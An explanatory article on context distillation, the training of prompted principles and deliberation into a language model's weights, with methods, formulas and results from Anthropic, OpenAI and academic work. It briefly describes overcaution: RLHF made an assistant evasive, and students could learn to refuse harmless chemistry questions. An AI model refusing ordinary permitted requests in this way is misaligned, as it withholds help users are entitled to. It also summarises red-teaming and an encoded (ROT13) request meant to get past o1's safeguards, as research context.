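# Context distillation: training prompted principles and deliberation into a model's weights

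## What does it mean to move a prompt into a model's weights?

Context distillation trains a language model to behave without a prompt the way it behaves with one. A developer writes a text that improves the model's answers, such as a page of principles, and records the model's answers with that text in its prompt. Training then adjusts the model's weights so that it gives similar answers without the text. Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic named the technique in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), while working towards an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. Developers have since applied the idea to long documents describing how a model should behave, and to the reasoning a model produces when instructed to consult them.

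### Prompts, weights and fine-tuning

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a large language model as a machine that predicts the next token, where a token is roughly a word. More precisely, the model takes in a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", a good model assigns nearly all the probability to "Paris" and divides the rest among thousands of other tokens. To write a passage, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine the probabilities the model computes for any given sequence. Developers first set them by pretraining, which means adjusting them until the model predicts an enormous collection of text well.

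A prompt is the text a model receives before it starts to write. It contains the user's request and often a "system prompt", in which the developer describes how the model should behave. The prompt changes the output but not the weights, so its effect lasts only as long as the text stays in the input. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) call this kind of knowledge "transient" because the model has to get it from the prompt again once the context resets.

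After pretraining, fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Each step adjusts the weights so that the example text becomes a little more probable, and the change applies to every later input.

### Why training on a text differs from prompting with it

Fine-tuning a model on a prompt makes the text of the prompt more probable, which is different from making the model behave as if it had been given the prompt. Askell and colleagues showed the difference with a list of numbers. A model prompted with the numbers from 1 to 63 assigns a very high probability to 64 as the next number. A model fine-tuned on the same list and started on an empty page does not begin with 64, because training has made the whole list more probable, and the list begins with 1. In their test, the fine-tuned models predicted the next number with very high probability once a sequence was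 under way, but they never learned that the first tokens should be 64, 65 and so on.

Let C be the context and X the text that comes after it. Prompting gives P(X|C), the probability of X given C. Fine-tuning on C changes P(X), the probability of X with no context, and makes texts that resemble C more likely. Context distillation aims to produce a new model whose P(X) matches the old model's P(X|C). In the counting example, the new model would start with 64 even with no context.

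The same thing happens with more important material. A model with fourteen sample conversations in its prompt treats the next question as the start of a fifteenth and answers in the same manner, whereas fine-tuning a model on the fourteen makes it more likely to write those conversations. The mismatch is probably worse with a list of rules, since a model can learn to recite a rule without learning to follow it. A few thousand words are also a tiny training set, and heavy training on it can damage the model's other abilities. However, Askell and colleagues also found that distillation's advantage over fine-tuning on the prompt shrank a good deal once they put a short prompt back in front of both models.

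In a more recent experiment, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025, *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*) tested the difference with one-sentence facts about fictional celebrities, for example that Daphne Barrington directed a film called *A Journey Through Time*. They fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on sentences that gave the name before the description, then supplied the description and tested whether the model could pick the right name. Its accuracy was near zero because it picked wrong names that had appeared at the ends of other training sentences. With the whole dataset in the prompt and no fine-tuning, the model scored close to the maximum.

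The researchers then had a model with the material in its prompt write rephrasings, reversals and further inferences, which they added to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model now did about as well as the prompted one. This method resembles context distillation because the training set includes what a model writes with the text in its prompt. The gap between plain fine-tuning and prompting was smaller for invented words ("femp are more dangerous than glon"), and plain fine-tuning got some reversals right when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge. Training on a text teaches a model something about its content, but the effect is narrower and harder to predict than that of putting the text in a prompt.

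### Teacher and student

In ordinary distillation, a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher model with different weights. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) point out in *Learning by Distilling Context* that in context distillation the teacher and student can begin as identical copies, with only the teacher receiving the context.

Suppose the context is the instruction "If a question about a medicine leaves out the patient's age, ask for it first", and a user wants to know how much ibuprofen to give for a fever. The teacher receives the instruction and the question, and asks how old the patient is. The student receives only the question and is trained to make the teacher's reply more probable. After training on many such questions, the student asks about age without the instruction. Questions about train times contribute almost nothing to this training, because the instruction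 does not change the teacher's answers to them and the two copies already agree. The developer's choice of practice questions therefore determines which parts of the context the student can learn.

Snell and colleagues compare the process to typing a friend's phone number until you can do it without consciously remembering the digits. Their student usually keeps a minimal prompt that makes the task clear, without the explanations and examples. In the framework of Ye and colleagues, the teacher may be a larger model, a frozen copy of the student, or the student itself with the context added, updated as training goes on. In each case, training reduces a measure of the difference between the teacher's probabilities and the student's.

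### What the context can contain

Much of the alignment work uses written principles. A developer's full account of how its model should behave is called a specification, model spec or constitution. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and separates hard rules from defaults that a user can override. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which gives reasons for its values, whereas the previous version listed standalone principles. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, put its length at over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times that of the published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5.

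OpenAI writes its Model Spec primarily for human readers, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), whereas Anthropic writes its constitution primarily for Claude. Both companies train their models to follow these documents, and neither assumes that the training fully works. OpenAI warns that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

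A context can also show the behaviour without describing it. The 2021 prompt consisted of fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words long in total, between a person and a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. Two of the researchers wrote it ad hoc, before any of the tests existed. The assistant never turned down a dangerous request in these conversations, yet the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour, apparently because it did not fit the character in the examples. In distillation, the student copies whatever effect the context has on the teacher, including effects that nobody wrote into it.

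A prompt can also instruct the model to deliberate, or work through a problem before answering. The steps it writes are called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Snell and colleagues had their teacher model add eight-digit numbers step by step on a "scratch-pad" before giving the sum. Safety training often combines such an instruction with a set of principles. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), the prompt contains a safety policy and an instruction to consult it before answering, and the model writes its reasoning about the policy followed by its answer.

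### What the student does without

When the teacher has written a reasoning trace, the developer must decide whether the student should write one too. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that keeps the reasoning and removes only the context. The developers put the relevant part of a safety specification in the system prompt, let a model write its reasoning and answer, and then delete the system prompt. The student trains on the reasoning and the answer, so it still reasons before it answers but has to supply the content of the specification from its weights.

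OpenAI gives an example from o1, a model it trained this way. A user wanted payment methods that would hide a pornographic website's owner from the police. The user encoded the request in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places, and asked o1 not to reveal the decoded message in its reply. In its reasoning trace, o1 decodes the message, refers to "the policy", classifies the request as seeking help with wrongdoing, and refuses.

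Snell and colleagues also removed the reasoning, keeping only the final answer from the teacher's output and training the student to produce it directly. For the addition problems, the student writes the sum of two eight-digit numbers with no intermediate steps. Such a student uses much less compute because it neither reads the instructions nor writes the working. However, its task is harder because it must find the answer without the many tokens of working the teacher used, and it leaves no working for a person to check.

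### Why remove the prompt at all

Processing a prompt takes computation every time someone uses the model. Snell and colleagues note that the instructions and scratch-pad can be more than ten times as long as the task itself, and in one of their experiments the student needed 11.1 times fewer tokens than the teacher. Developers can reduce this computation by storing the processed prompt and reusing it, so saving computation is a weaker reason to distill a fixed system prompt than to distill reasoning, which the model must generate anew for each question.

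A prompt also takes up space in the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once. The 2021 models had a window of 8,192 tokens, and the fourteen conversations left only about 1,500 for anything else. Windows have since grown so much that a specification of 35,000 tokens now fits easily. Distillation can still get around the limit, because a single student can be trained on several contexts at once, as Snell and colleagues did, and their combined length can exceed what any one prompt could hold.

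The most important reason for alignment is that a prompt works only where someone has included it. A company that builds a product on a model writes its own system prompt, and a person who downloads the weights may not write one, but behaviour trained into the weights is present in both cases. Willison recounts how, in late 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that was not in its system prompt. Anthropic confirmed that the document was used in training. Claude is only partly an example of context distillation, because Anthropic says that Claude uses the constitution to write several kinds of training data. Responses in line with the constitution's values fit the definition well, but material that teaches its content is closer to training on the text itself.

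One drawback of moving a prompt into the weights is that changing it then takes another round of training, whereas anyone can read a prompt and edit it in a minute. In *Reasoning over Boundaries*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue for this reason that specifications should stay in the prompt, since the rules differ between applications and keep changing.

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, care about context distillation because a model may judge better when its prompt tells it to consult principles and think, and distillation might make that better judgement the default. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that such prompting helps. With the specification in the prompt, a procedure that made the open model Qwen3-14B reason over the rules in stages raised its compliance score from 51.03% to 62.92%. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and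 Wolfe (2026) found that GPT-5 Thinking, which reasons before it answers, complied with OpenAI's Model Spec on 89% of test prompts, compared with 82% for GPT-5 Instant. The gap was smaller for later models, with 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 84% for GPT-5.3 Instant. Guo and Wolfe used GPT-5 Thinking as the automated grader.

### The retained share

To compare experiments that use different tests, it helps to ask what fraction of the prompt's benefit the student keeps. Call this the retained share:

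retained share = (student's score − baseline score) / (prompted score − baseline score)

The baseline is the original model with neither the prompt nor extra training. In an invented example, a model answers 40% of test questions acceptably on its own and 80% with a page of principles in its prompt. After distillation, the student answers 70% acceptably without the page. The prompt added 40 points and the student kept 30 of them, so the retained share is 30/40, or 75%. A student that scored 84% would outperform the prompted teacher and have a retained share of 110%, while one that scored below 40% would have a negative share. The formula also works for measures where lower is better, such as the rate of toxic replies, because both differences change sign.

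Snell and colleagues used the same two quantities, calling the gain from adding material to the prompt the "in-context margin" and the gain from training the "distillation margin". The retained share is the distillation margin divided by the in-context margin. Other researchers report similar measures. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a grading model trained on reasoning it had written with an expert grader's feedback in its prompt recovered about 80% of "the performance gap". The upper end of such a gap need not be the prompted model's own score, so recovering 80% of it can mean something different from a retained share of 80%.

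The retained share is unreliable when the prompt improved the score only slightly. If the prompted score is 82% and the baseline is 80%, a one-point error in the student's score changes the retained share by 50 percentage points. A retained share of 100% also doesn't mean that the student and teacher behave alike, since two models can get the same score while failing on different questions.

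## How is the training done, step by step?

Every version of context distillation compares the teacher's next-token probabilities with the student's on the same text, then adjusts the student's weights to bring the two closer. The versions differ in who wrote the text, how they measure the gap, and whether the teacher changes during training. A student rarely copies its teacher perfectly, and these choices affect what kind of mistakes it makes.

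### The 2021 recipe

Askell and colleagues wrote their training objective in one line:

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here θ stands for the student's weights, and C and X are the context and the text after it, as before. The original model is p₀ and the student is p_θ. L is the loss, the number that training tries to make small. D_KL is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. At a single position in the text it is

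D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(token) × log( P(token) / Q(token) )

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. The result is zero if P and Q are identical, and it grows when Q gives little probability to tokens that P favours. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

The researchers put their fourteen conversations in front of samples of existing text. Half of the samples came from ordinary pretraining data and half from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, with the assistant's label added before each answer to make it look like a dialogue. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, processed each sample once without generating text, and they stored the 50 highest next-token probabilities at every position. They then removed the conversations and fine-tuned models of all sizes to match the 50 stored probabilities at each position and the total probability of the rest of the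 vocabulary.

Every student except the largest therefore learned from a model that was bigger as well as prompted, so this is partly ordinary distillation. People wrote the training text, so the students learned how the prompt changes predictions about web text. They were not trained on answers written by a prompted model.

### A general framework

Snell and colleagues describe a more general procedure, for which the developer supplies four things:

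- a source of inputs, D, such as a pool of user requests
- a teacher template, which wraps each input in instructions, examples or principles
- a student template, which leaves most or all of that out
- an answer extractor, f, which selects the part of the teacher's output that the student should learn

Suppose the input is "Write a threatening letter to my landlord, who is keeping my deposit." The teacher template adds two pages of principles and an instruction to think them through. The teacher writes a paragraph of reasoning and then a firm letter that cites the law and makes no threats. The student template contains only the request. The extractor determines whether the student learns to write the reasoning and the letter or only the letter.

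Written as a loss, the objective is

L(θ) = −E[ log P_θ( f(y) | T_student(x) ) ]

where E means an average, x is an input from D, and y is what the teacher writes in response to T_teacher(x). The loss is high when the student gives a low probability to the extracted answer. The teacher's weights stay fixed throughout.

A developer can combine several of these operations. Simultaneous distillation trains one student on the summed losses for several contexts, each with its own inputs and templates. Sequential distillation trains on one context at a time and starts each round from the previous student, so a later round can overwrite what the student learned in an earlier one. In recursive distillation, which Snell and colleagues credit to Choi and colleagues (2022), each student becomes the teacher for the next round.

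For a long specification, a developer could distill the chapters simultaneously and use a sequential round whenever a rule changes. But no teacher's prompt would contain more than one chapter, so the training would include no examples of weighing one chapter against another. This would probably be the biggest problem for a specification that ranks its principles.

### Sampled text or matched probabilities

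The simplest way to train the student is to let the teacher write answers and fine-tune on them. Suppose the teacher would begin a reply with "How" 70% of the time and "First" 30% of the time. One sampled reply shows the student only one of these words. Over many samples, the student's average loss is

−Σ P(token) × log Q(token) = H(P) + D_KL(P ‖ Q)

where P is the teacher's distribution, Q is the student's, and H(P) is the teacher's entropy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are. The student cannot change H(P), so the only way for it to reduce the loss is to reduce the KL divergence. Training on sampled text therefore has the same goal as matching the probabilities, but each sample carries less information.

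Snell and colleagues rejected plain sampling because it wastes information and makes the updates noisy. Instead, they trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities. Storing 50,000 to 100,000 probabilities for every position takes a lot of memory, so they approximated the teacher's distribution with 100 sampled tokens per position.

Sampled text still has practical advantages. It works when the developer can get a model's answers but not its probabilities, and a person can read the answers and remove bad ones before training.

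### Exposure bias

A student trained on the teacher's text learns to predict each token from preceding text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue text it wrote itself. This mismatch is called exposure bias.

In the earlier example, the teacher follows an instruction to ask for the patient's age before giving a dose, so every training reply opens with a question. A half-trained student might still begin with "Take 400 mg". No training example shows how to continue from there, so the student will probably finish the sentence as the original model would have.

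Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues point out in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) that such errors compound, because each one takes the student further from the passages it trained on. A student with a 1% chance of straying at each token would complete a 200-token reply without straying only about 13% of the time.

### On-policy context distillation

Ye and colleagues address exposure bias by training the student on its own replies. Their algorithm has five steps:

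1. Take a request x from the training set, together with the context c.
2. Have the student write a reply y without seeing c.
3. Give the teacher c, x and y as one text, and compute its next-token probabilities at every position in y. The teacher writes nothing.
4. At each position, compute the KL divergence from the student's probabilities to the teacher's, using only the 256 tokens that the student rates most probable.
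5. Average these values over the reply, update the student to reduce the average, and start again with fresh replies from the updated student.

The loss is

L(θ) = E[ (1/|y|) Σ_t D_KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_teacher(· | c, x, y_<t) ) ]

where |y| is the length of the reply, y_<t is the part of it before position t, and π_θ and π_teacher are the two models' next-token distributions. Ye and colleagues ran 50 updates with 128 requests each.

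Suppose the student answers the ibuprofen question with "Take 400 mg every six hours." At the first position, the teacher, which has the instruction in its context, gives "How" a much higher probability than "Take", so the update makes "Take" less probable. At the end of the sentence, the teacher's most probable continuation might be "but first tell me the patient's age". The student can then learn to recover from a bad start, which it would never have learned from the teacher's own replies.

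Training scores each token by dividing the teacher's probability for it by the student's and taking the logarithm of the result. A positive score means the student should use the token more often in that position, and a negative score means less often. Ordinary reinforcement learning usually gives one score to a whole reply, which doesn't show which words deserved it.

The on-policy method takes more computation and time than fine-tuning on a fixed dataset because the student has to write new replies throughout training. Shenfeld and colleagues report that their similar method takes about 2.5 times the computation and four times the running time. They also had trouble when the target behaviour was far from what the student already did, such as when they tried to get a model that answers directly to write out its reasoning. This limits the method's use for distilling deliberation. Training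 on the teacher's text may work better there because that text contains the reasoning.

Ye and colleagues compared their method with a version that both trained on the teacher's text and used the other direction of KL divergence, so we can't tell from their results how much of the advantage came from on-policy training. Shenfeld and colleagues ran a cleaner test on a task of choosing the right software tool. Using the same teacher throughout, they trained some students on its sampled answers and others to match its probabilities on a fixed set of its answers. Both groups did worse than students trained on their own replies.

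### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of the two distributions matters. Forward KL, D_KL(teacher ‖ student), weights each difference in log probability by the teacher's probability, while reverse KL, D_KL(student ‖ teacher), weights it by the student's. Askell and colleagues used forward KL, and Ye and colleagues used reverse KL.

Suppose the teacher gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. A flat student gives each answer one third, while a peaked student gives them 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05.

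| Student | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat: 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Peaked: 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

Forward KL is lower for the flat student. The peaked student rarely gives the third answer, which the teacher gives about half the time, and that answer alone adds 0.49 × log(0.49/0.05), or 1.12 nats, to the peaked student's forward KL. Reverse KL is lower for the peaked student. The flat student assigns a third of its probability to an answer that the teacher almost never gives, which adds 0.33 × log(0.33/0.02), or about 0.94 nats, to its reverse KL. The other terms are mostly negative, so the totals in the table are smaller.

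Suppose the principles ask for honesty and kindness, and a user shares a weak short story. The first and third answers are both good, one starting with the story's strengths and the other with its main problem. The second says the story is ready to publish. The teacher gives an acceptable answer 98% of the time, the peaked student 95% and the flat student 67%. The peaked student would score almost as well as the teacher on a test that only counted violations, even though it usually gives the same good answer while the teacher chooses evenly between the two.

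The flat student's error is clearly worse when a rule forbids something outright, but losing variety is also a failure when the principles leave room for judgement or ask the model to present several points of view. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) warns that reverse KL may concentrate on some of the teacher's preferred answers at the expense of others, especially when the teacher is uncertain. Actual training compares tokens rather than whole answers, but the first few words of a reply often determine which answer it gives.

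A student that matches its teacher exactly has a loss of zero in both directions. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, show that the two directions also give nearly the same updates when the student is close to the teacher. The choice of direction matters when the student starts far from the teacher or cannot reproduce its behaviour.

They also prove that a student trained to a stable point with forward KL has higher entropy than its teacher, by exactly the KL divergence that remains. The flat student fits this rule, since its entropy is 1.10 nats, the teacher's is 0.78, and the difference is the 0.32 in the table. Reverse KL has no such guarantee, but it usually lowers entropy.

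Researchers often pair reverse KL with on-policy training because one mathematical derivation leads to both, but a developer can choose them separately. Zucchet and Linderman tried all four combinations on a small Qwen3 model that learned maths from larger ones. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whether the student or the teacher had written the text. Training on the student's own text raised entropy slightly, but this effect was two to three times smaller than that of the KL direction. If an on-policy student keeps giving the same answer, reverse KL is a more likely cause than on-policy training.

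### Teachers with privileged information

The methods so far usually use one fixed text as the context. Several groups have since given the teacher a different context for each question. Machine-learning researchers call such context privileged information, which *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) defines as any signal available during training but not at test time. According to the same paper, on-policy self-distillation is appealing because the teacher is the same model with extra information, so it needs no second set of weights, and because it gives feedback on every token of the student's own output.

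Shenfeld and colleagues use a worked demonstration as the context. The teacher's prompt contains the question, an example response and a request to answer in its own way, which discourages copying. On the tool-choice task, the base model solved 42% of the problems without a demonstration and all of them with one. The prompted teacher differed from the base model by 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations. The student therefore had less to change, which may help it keep its other abilities.

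In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) give the teacher the reference solution to a maths problem, and the teacher then scores the student's attempt token by token. They found that the largest gaps between teacher and student often came from style, such as connecting words, and that these outweighed the gaps in the mathematics. They capped how much any single vocabulary entry could add to the loss, which stabilised training. Distilling principles might run into the same problem if the principles change a model's tone more than its decisions.

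*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback on the student's own attempt as the context. In one example, a user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes one that includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." The same model then rescores its code with this feedback in the prompt. Most tokens keep about the same probability, but the few where the mistake occurs become less likely. If a task gives no written feedback, the method uses a successful attempt at the same question instead.

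| Work | What only the teacher receives | Training text | Loss | Teacher's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues | Fourteen conversations | Existing text by people | Forward KL | Fixed |
| Snell and colleagues | Instructions, examples | Teacher's answers | Forward KL | Fixed |
| Ye and colleagues | System prompt or notes from past problems | Student's answers | Reverse KL | Fixed by default |
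| Shenfeld and colleagues | A demonstration for each question | Student's answers | Forward KL in practice | Slow average of the student's |
| Zhao and colleagues | A solution for each question | Student's answers | Forward KL, capped | Fixed |
| Hübotter and colleagues | Feedback on each attempt | Student's answers | Jensen–Shannon | Slow average, or blend with the original |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence in the last row compares the teacher and the student with a mixture of the two, so it falls between forward and reverse KL. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes another option, in which the student is rewarded for completing the task, minus a penalty equal to its reverse KL from the informed teacher. The student can then depart from the teacher when the gain in reward outweighs the added penalty.

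In these methods, the student cannot match the teacher, because the teacher has a new solution each time and the student has no way to infer what that solution contains. A teacher used to distil principles always has the same page of them, so the right output depends only on the request and the student can, at least in theory, match the teacher. The choice of loss may therefore matter less for a fixed specification than results from maths suggest.

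It is also unclear how much the privileged information contributes. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) built a set of 5,319 maths problems with six kinds of reference, from the bare answer to a full reasoning trace. They also included a control in which the teacher had no reference. Much of the improvement in Qwen3-1.7B also appeared in the control. After 100 updates, training with the bare answer or the full trace each gave a score only about 0.6 points above the control, a difference that could be due to chance. Training with a polished solution gave a score 1.3 points above the control, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for six comparisons. Even training with a wrong answer taken from another problem improved the model.

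This is probably because the teacher had reasoning on and scored replies that the student had written with reasoning off. The two therefore differed even without a reference, so the student still had something to learn. Anyone who distills principles with a reasoning teacher needs to run the same control, removing the principles and changing nothing else. Otherwise, they may attribute the effects of reasoning to the principles.

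### Choices that matter in practice

Most of the evidence favours forward KL over reverse KL, even for on-policy training. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model for 50 updates, and its score on a 2025 maths competition rose from 36.7 to 43.9 with forward KL, compared with 37.5 for reverse KL and 36.9 for Jensen–Shannon. Shenfeld and colleagues derived their method from reverse KL but found that forward KL worked best. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports higher scores for forward KL at most checkpoints on science questions, although the two versions also estimated the divergence differently. These experiments tested skills and knowledge, where a wider range of attempts can help a model find the right answer. Results might differ when training on principles with strict prohibitions.

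**Which inputs to train on.** The inputs must cover the situations where the context changes the answer, and they must not let the student take a shortcut. Snell and colleagues gave each of four classification tasks an index number, so the student saw a label such as "[0]" where the teacher saw full instructions. They then reassigned the numbers and trained again. In one version, each number appeared only with inputs from its own task. The student reached 68% accuracy with the right number but still reached 61% with the wrong one, so it was mostly recognising the task from the input and ignoring the number. When they mixed inputs from all the tasks under every number, accuracy was 70% with the right number and 16% with the wrong one.

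A similar shortcut could affect safety training. If the only chemistry questions in the training set are dangerous ones that the teacher refuses, the student could learn to refuse all chemistry questions. Including harmless chemistry questions would help the student learn to distinguish them from dangerous ones.

Using the constantly changing student as its own teacher (a "live" teacher) works worse than using a frozen one. Ye and colleagues got 53.9% on the puzzle game Sokoban with a frozen teacher and 18.8% with a live one. On medical questions, they got 56.8% and 50.0%. They picked the Sokoban checkpoints by test accuracy, which inflates the scores, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. Zucchet and Linderman found that a live teacher could also make entropy collapse, because any variety the student loses is also missing from its next teacher.

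Shenfeld and colleagues got the best results by moving the teacher's weights a small step, between 1% and 5% of the way, towards the student's after each update. A frozen teacher was stable in their tests but did less well because it did not benefit from what the student had learned. For alignment, a frozen teacher has the advantage that a developer can check its behaviour once, before training, whereas a moving teacher may interpret the same principles differently by the end.

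**How to filter the outputs.** With sampled text, a developer can discard bad answers before the student trains on them. Zhao and colleagues describe two earlier methods, STaR and ReST, in which a model writes solutions and then trains on those that pass a check, such as reaching the known answer. Without an answer key, a developer can take a majority vote or have another model grade each answer against the principles. If 80% of a teacher's answers are acceptable and a perfect filter removes the rest, the student trains only on acceptable answers and could end up better than the teacher. If the grader makes consistent errors, the student learns those too.

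On-policy training needs this kind of filter less, because the teacher's scores on a bad reply can show where it went wrong. Ye and colleagues filtered the context instead. In one version of their experiment, they generated 300 candidate sets of notes from past problems, tested each as a prompt on new problems, and distilled the best one. A developer could test several drafts of a specification this way before training on any of them.

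A student model can pick up unwanted phrases from its teacher even when its answers are good. In work by Shenfeld and colleagues, students sometimes began replies with "Based on the text..." when they had no text, because their teachers had been given one. Leaving the first few tokens of each reply out of the loss mostly fixed this without reducing accuracy, though the researchers call it a heuristic. A student distilled from principles could similarly mention guidelines that the user has never seen.

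## What did the first distilled prompts and principles achieve?

In 2021, Anthropic had large pretrained models but no assistant. A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with more questions. Askell and colleagues wanted to know how far a prompt alone could turn such a model into a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and whether the effect would remain after distillation. They considered the result a baseline for more elaborate methods, which Anthropic had moved on to within about a year.

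### The 2021 experiment

The GitHub user jareddk posted the text of the prompt as *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*. It opens with a short description of the assistant as polite, honest and "humble-but-knowledgeable", and says that it doesn't let caution get too much in the way of being useful. The fourteen conversations follow. In one, a person asks about the June 1996 election in Bangladesh. The assistant recommends Google or Wikipedia because its memory is hazy, then gives the result as it remembers it and asks the person to check. In another, a person with a tingling hand doesn't want to wait for hours in an emergency room. The assistant explains that it has no medical training and goes through a list of warning signs.

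The researchers tested seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Their main test had about 200 questions with two possible answers each, roughly fifty each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and "other". The models wrote nothing in this test. For each answer a to a question q, the researchers computed

log( P(a|q) / P(a) )

and counted the model as correct if the better answer had the higher value. They divided by P(a), the probability of the same answer with no question before it, because long answers are improbable simply for being long. Without this correction, a model would tend to favour "I don't know" over a careful paragraph.

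Larger models did better on this test even without a prompt. The prompt raised accuracy and made it increase faster with model size. The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones. Harmlessness improved too, although the prompt contained no refusals. Askell and colleagues found this "mildly encouraging but unsurprising", since larger models are better at inferring from a prompt what kind of text they are in.

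I would be cautious about this result for two reasons.

Catherine Olsson and Jared Kaplan wrote the prompt and also helped to write the test questions, so both may reflect personal preferences that have little to do with harm. In the test, the models only had to choose the better of two answers, which is easier than writing one. They scored highest on honesty, which the researchers found "a bit ironic" because the same models made things up in conversation.

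Another group designed TruthfulQA, and the prompt's writers had not seen it, so it avoids the problem of shared authorship. Its questions invite common misconceptions, and larger models tend to do worse on them. Distillation slightly improved the largest models' scores, enough that larger models seemed more accurate than smaller ones. But a prompt made of TruthfulQA examples helped much more, and the researchers concluded that the test does not pose a difficult alignment problem.

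To measure toxicity, the researchers had the models continue 1,000 sentence openings, half of them toxic, from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. The models wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each opening, and an automatic detector scored them from 0 to 1. Without the prompt, toxicity rose steadily with model size. Prompting and distillation reduced it by similar amounts. On toxic openings, the larger reductions appeared only at around 12 billion parameters.

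Part of this reduction may have nothing to do with the fourteen conversations, because the prompted and distilled models received each opening inside a request to complete it with "something non-toxic", whereas the plain models received only the opening. The researchers did remove another artefact by blocking the models from writing the user's reply. Some models had finished the sentence and then added such a reply, typically a cheerful thank-you, which lowered the toxicity score by more than the prompt or the distillation did.

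Askell and colleagues also looked for an "alignment tax", a loss of ability caused by alignment training. On Lambada, where a model predicts the last word of a passage, prompting and distillation both lowered accuracy slightly, by about the same amount at every model size. The formatting of the passages affected accuracy much more. On two Python programming tests, the prompt worsened the small models' results but improved those of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models.

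Finally, contractors chatted with pairs of models and chose the more helpful and honest reply, about 6,000 times in all. They preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time. (The detailed results give the distilled model 46% of the wins at both sizes tested, which implies 54% for the prompted model.) Askell and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that distillation lost something. Even a 4-point shortfall may matter, because these contractors were not sensitive judges. They preferred the 52-billion-parameter model to the 13-billion one only 55% of the time, though the researchers did not believe the two were equally capable.

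The contractors also compared the full prompt with a prompt containing a single conversation. The model with the short prompt won 44% of the time at 13 billion parameters and 47% at 52 billion. By this measure, distilling fourteen conversations worked about as well as prompting the model with one. The test didn't include an unprompted model, because it would not have kept to the conversation format, so the share of the full prompt's benefit that distillation retained is unknown.

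This fits the finding that distillation's advantage over fine-tuning shrank once the model was again given a short prompt, which contained only two sample conversations. Much of what the model learned from distillation may have been that the text is a conversation with an assistant, which a model can also learn from a brief example.

### From a distilled prompt to human feedback

The 2021 tests used fixed questions, and the prompt worked less well against people trying to get around it. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked 324 crowdworkers to make Anthropic's models say harmful things, and collected 38,961 attempts. Models prompted with the fourteen conversations were not significantly harder to attack than plain models. The researchers note that this is inconsistent with the 2021 results.

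One likely reason is that an attacker, unlike a list of questions, can adapt over several turns. The baseline also differed, because Ganguli and colleagues gave their "plain" models one sample conversation to get them to hold a dialogue. The contractors' ratings in 2021 suggest that one conversation gives much of the benefit of fourteen.

In the same study, models that Anthropic had trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did become harder to attack as they got larger. In RLHF, people compare pairs of replies, a "preference model" learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to write replies that the preference model scores highly.

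Context distillation helped get this method started. At the beginning of the project described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the distilled 52-billion-parameter model was the only one available for crowdworkers to talk to. Conversations with it produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. The reinforcement learning also started from the distilled model.

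The preference model reached 86% on the 2021 comparison questions, well above the distilled models and above the average human score of 75%. This shows that tens of thousands of human choices contained information about good answers that the distilled models had not gained from the prompt. The higher score does not make the preference model a better assistant, because it can only judge replies, not write them.

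By the end of 2022, Anthropic had dropped the distillation step. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started RLHF directly from pretrained models. They had seen little benefit from distilling the prompt first, because reinforcement learning improved the models much more.

### Constitutional AI: training on revised answers

The same work brought back a form of context distillation, this time with written principles. RLHF had needed tens of thousands of human judgements about harm, too many for anyone to read through or summarise. It had also made the assistant evasive, because crowdworkers rewarded it for avoiding difficult subjects. Bai and colleagues replaced the human judgements about harm with a "constitution" of short instructions, using 16 in the first, supervised stage of training.

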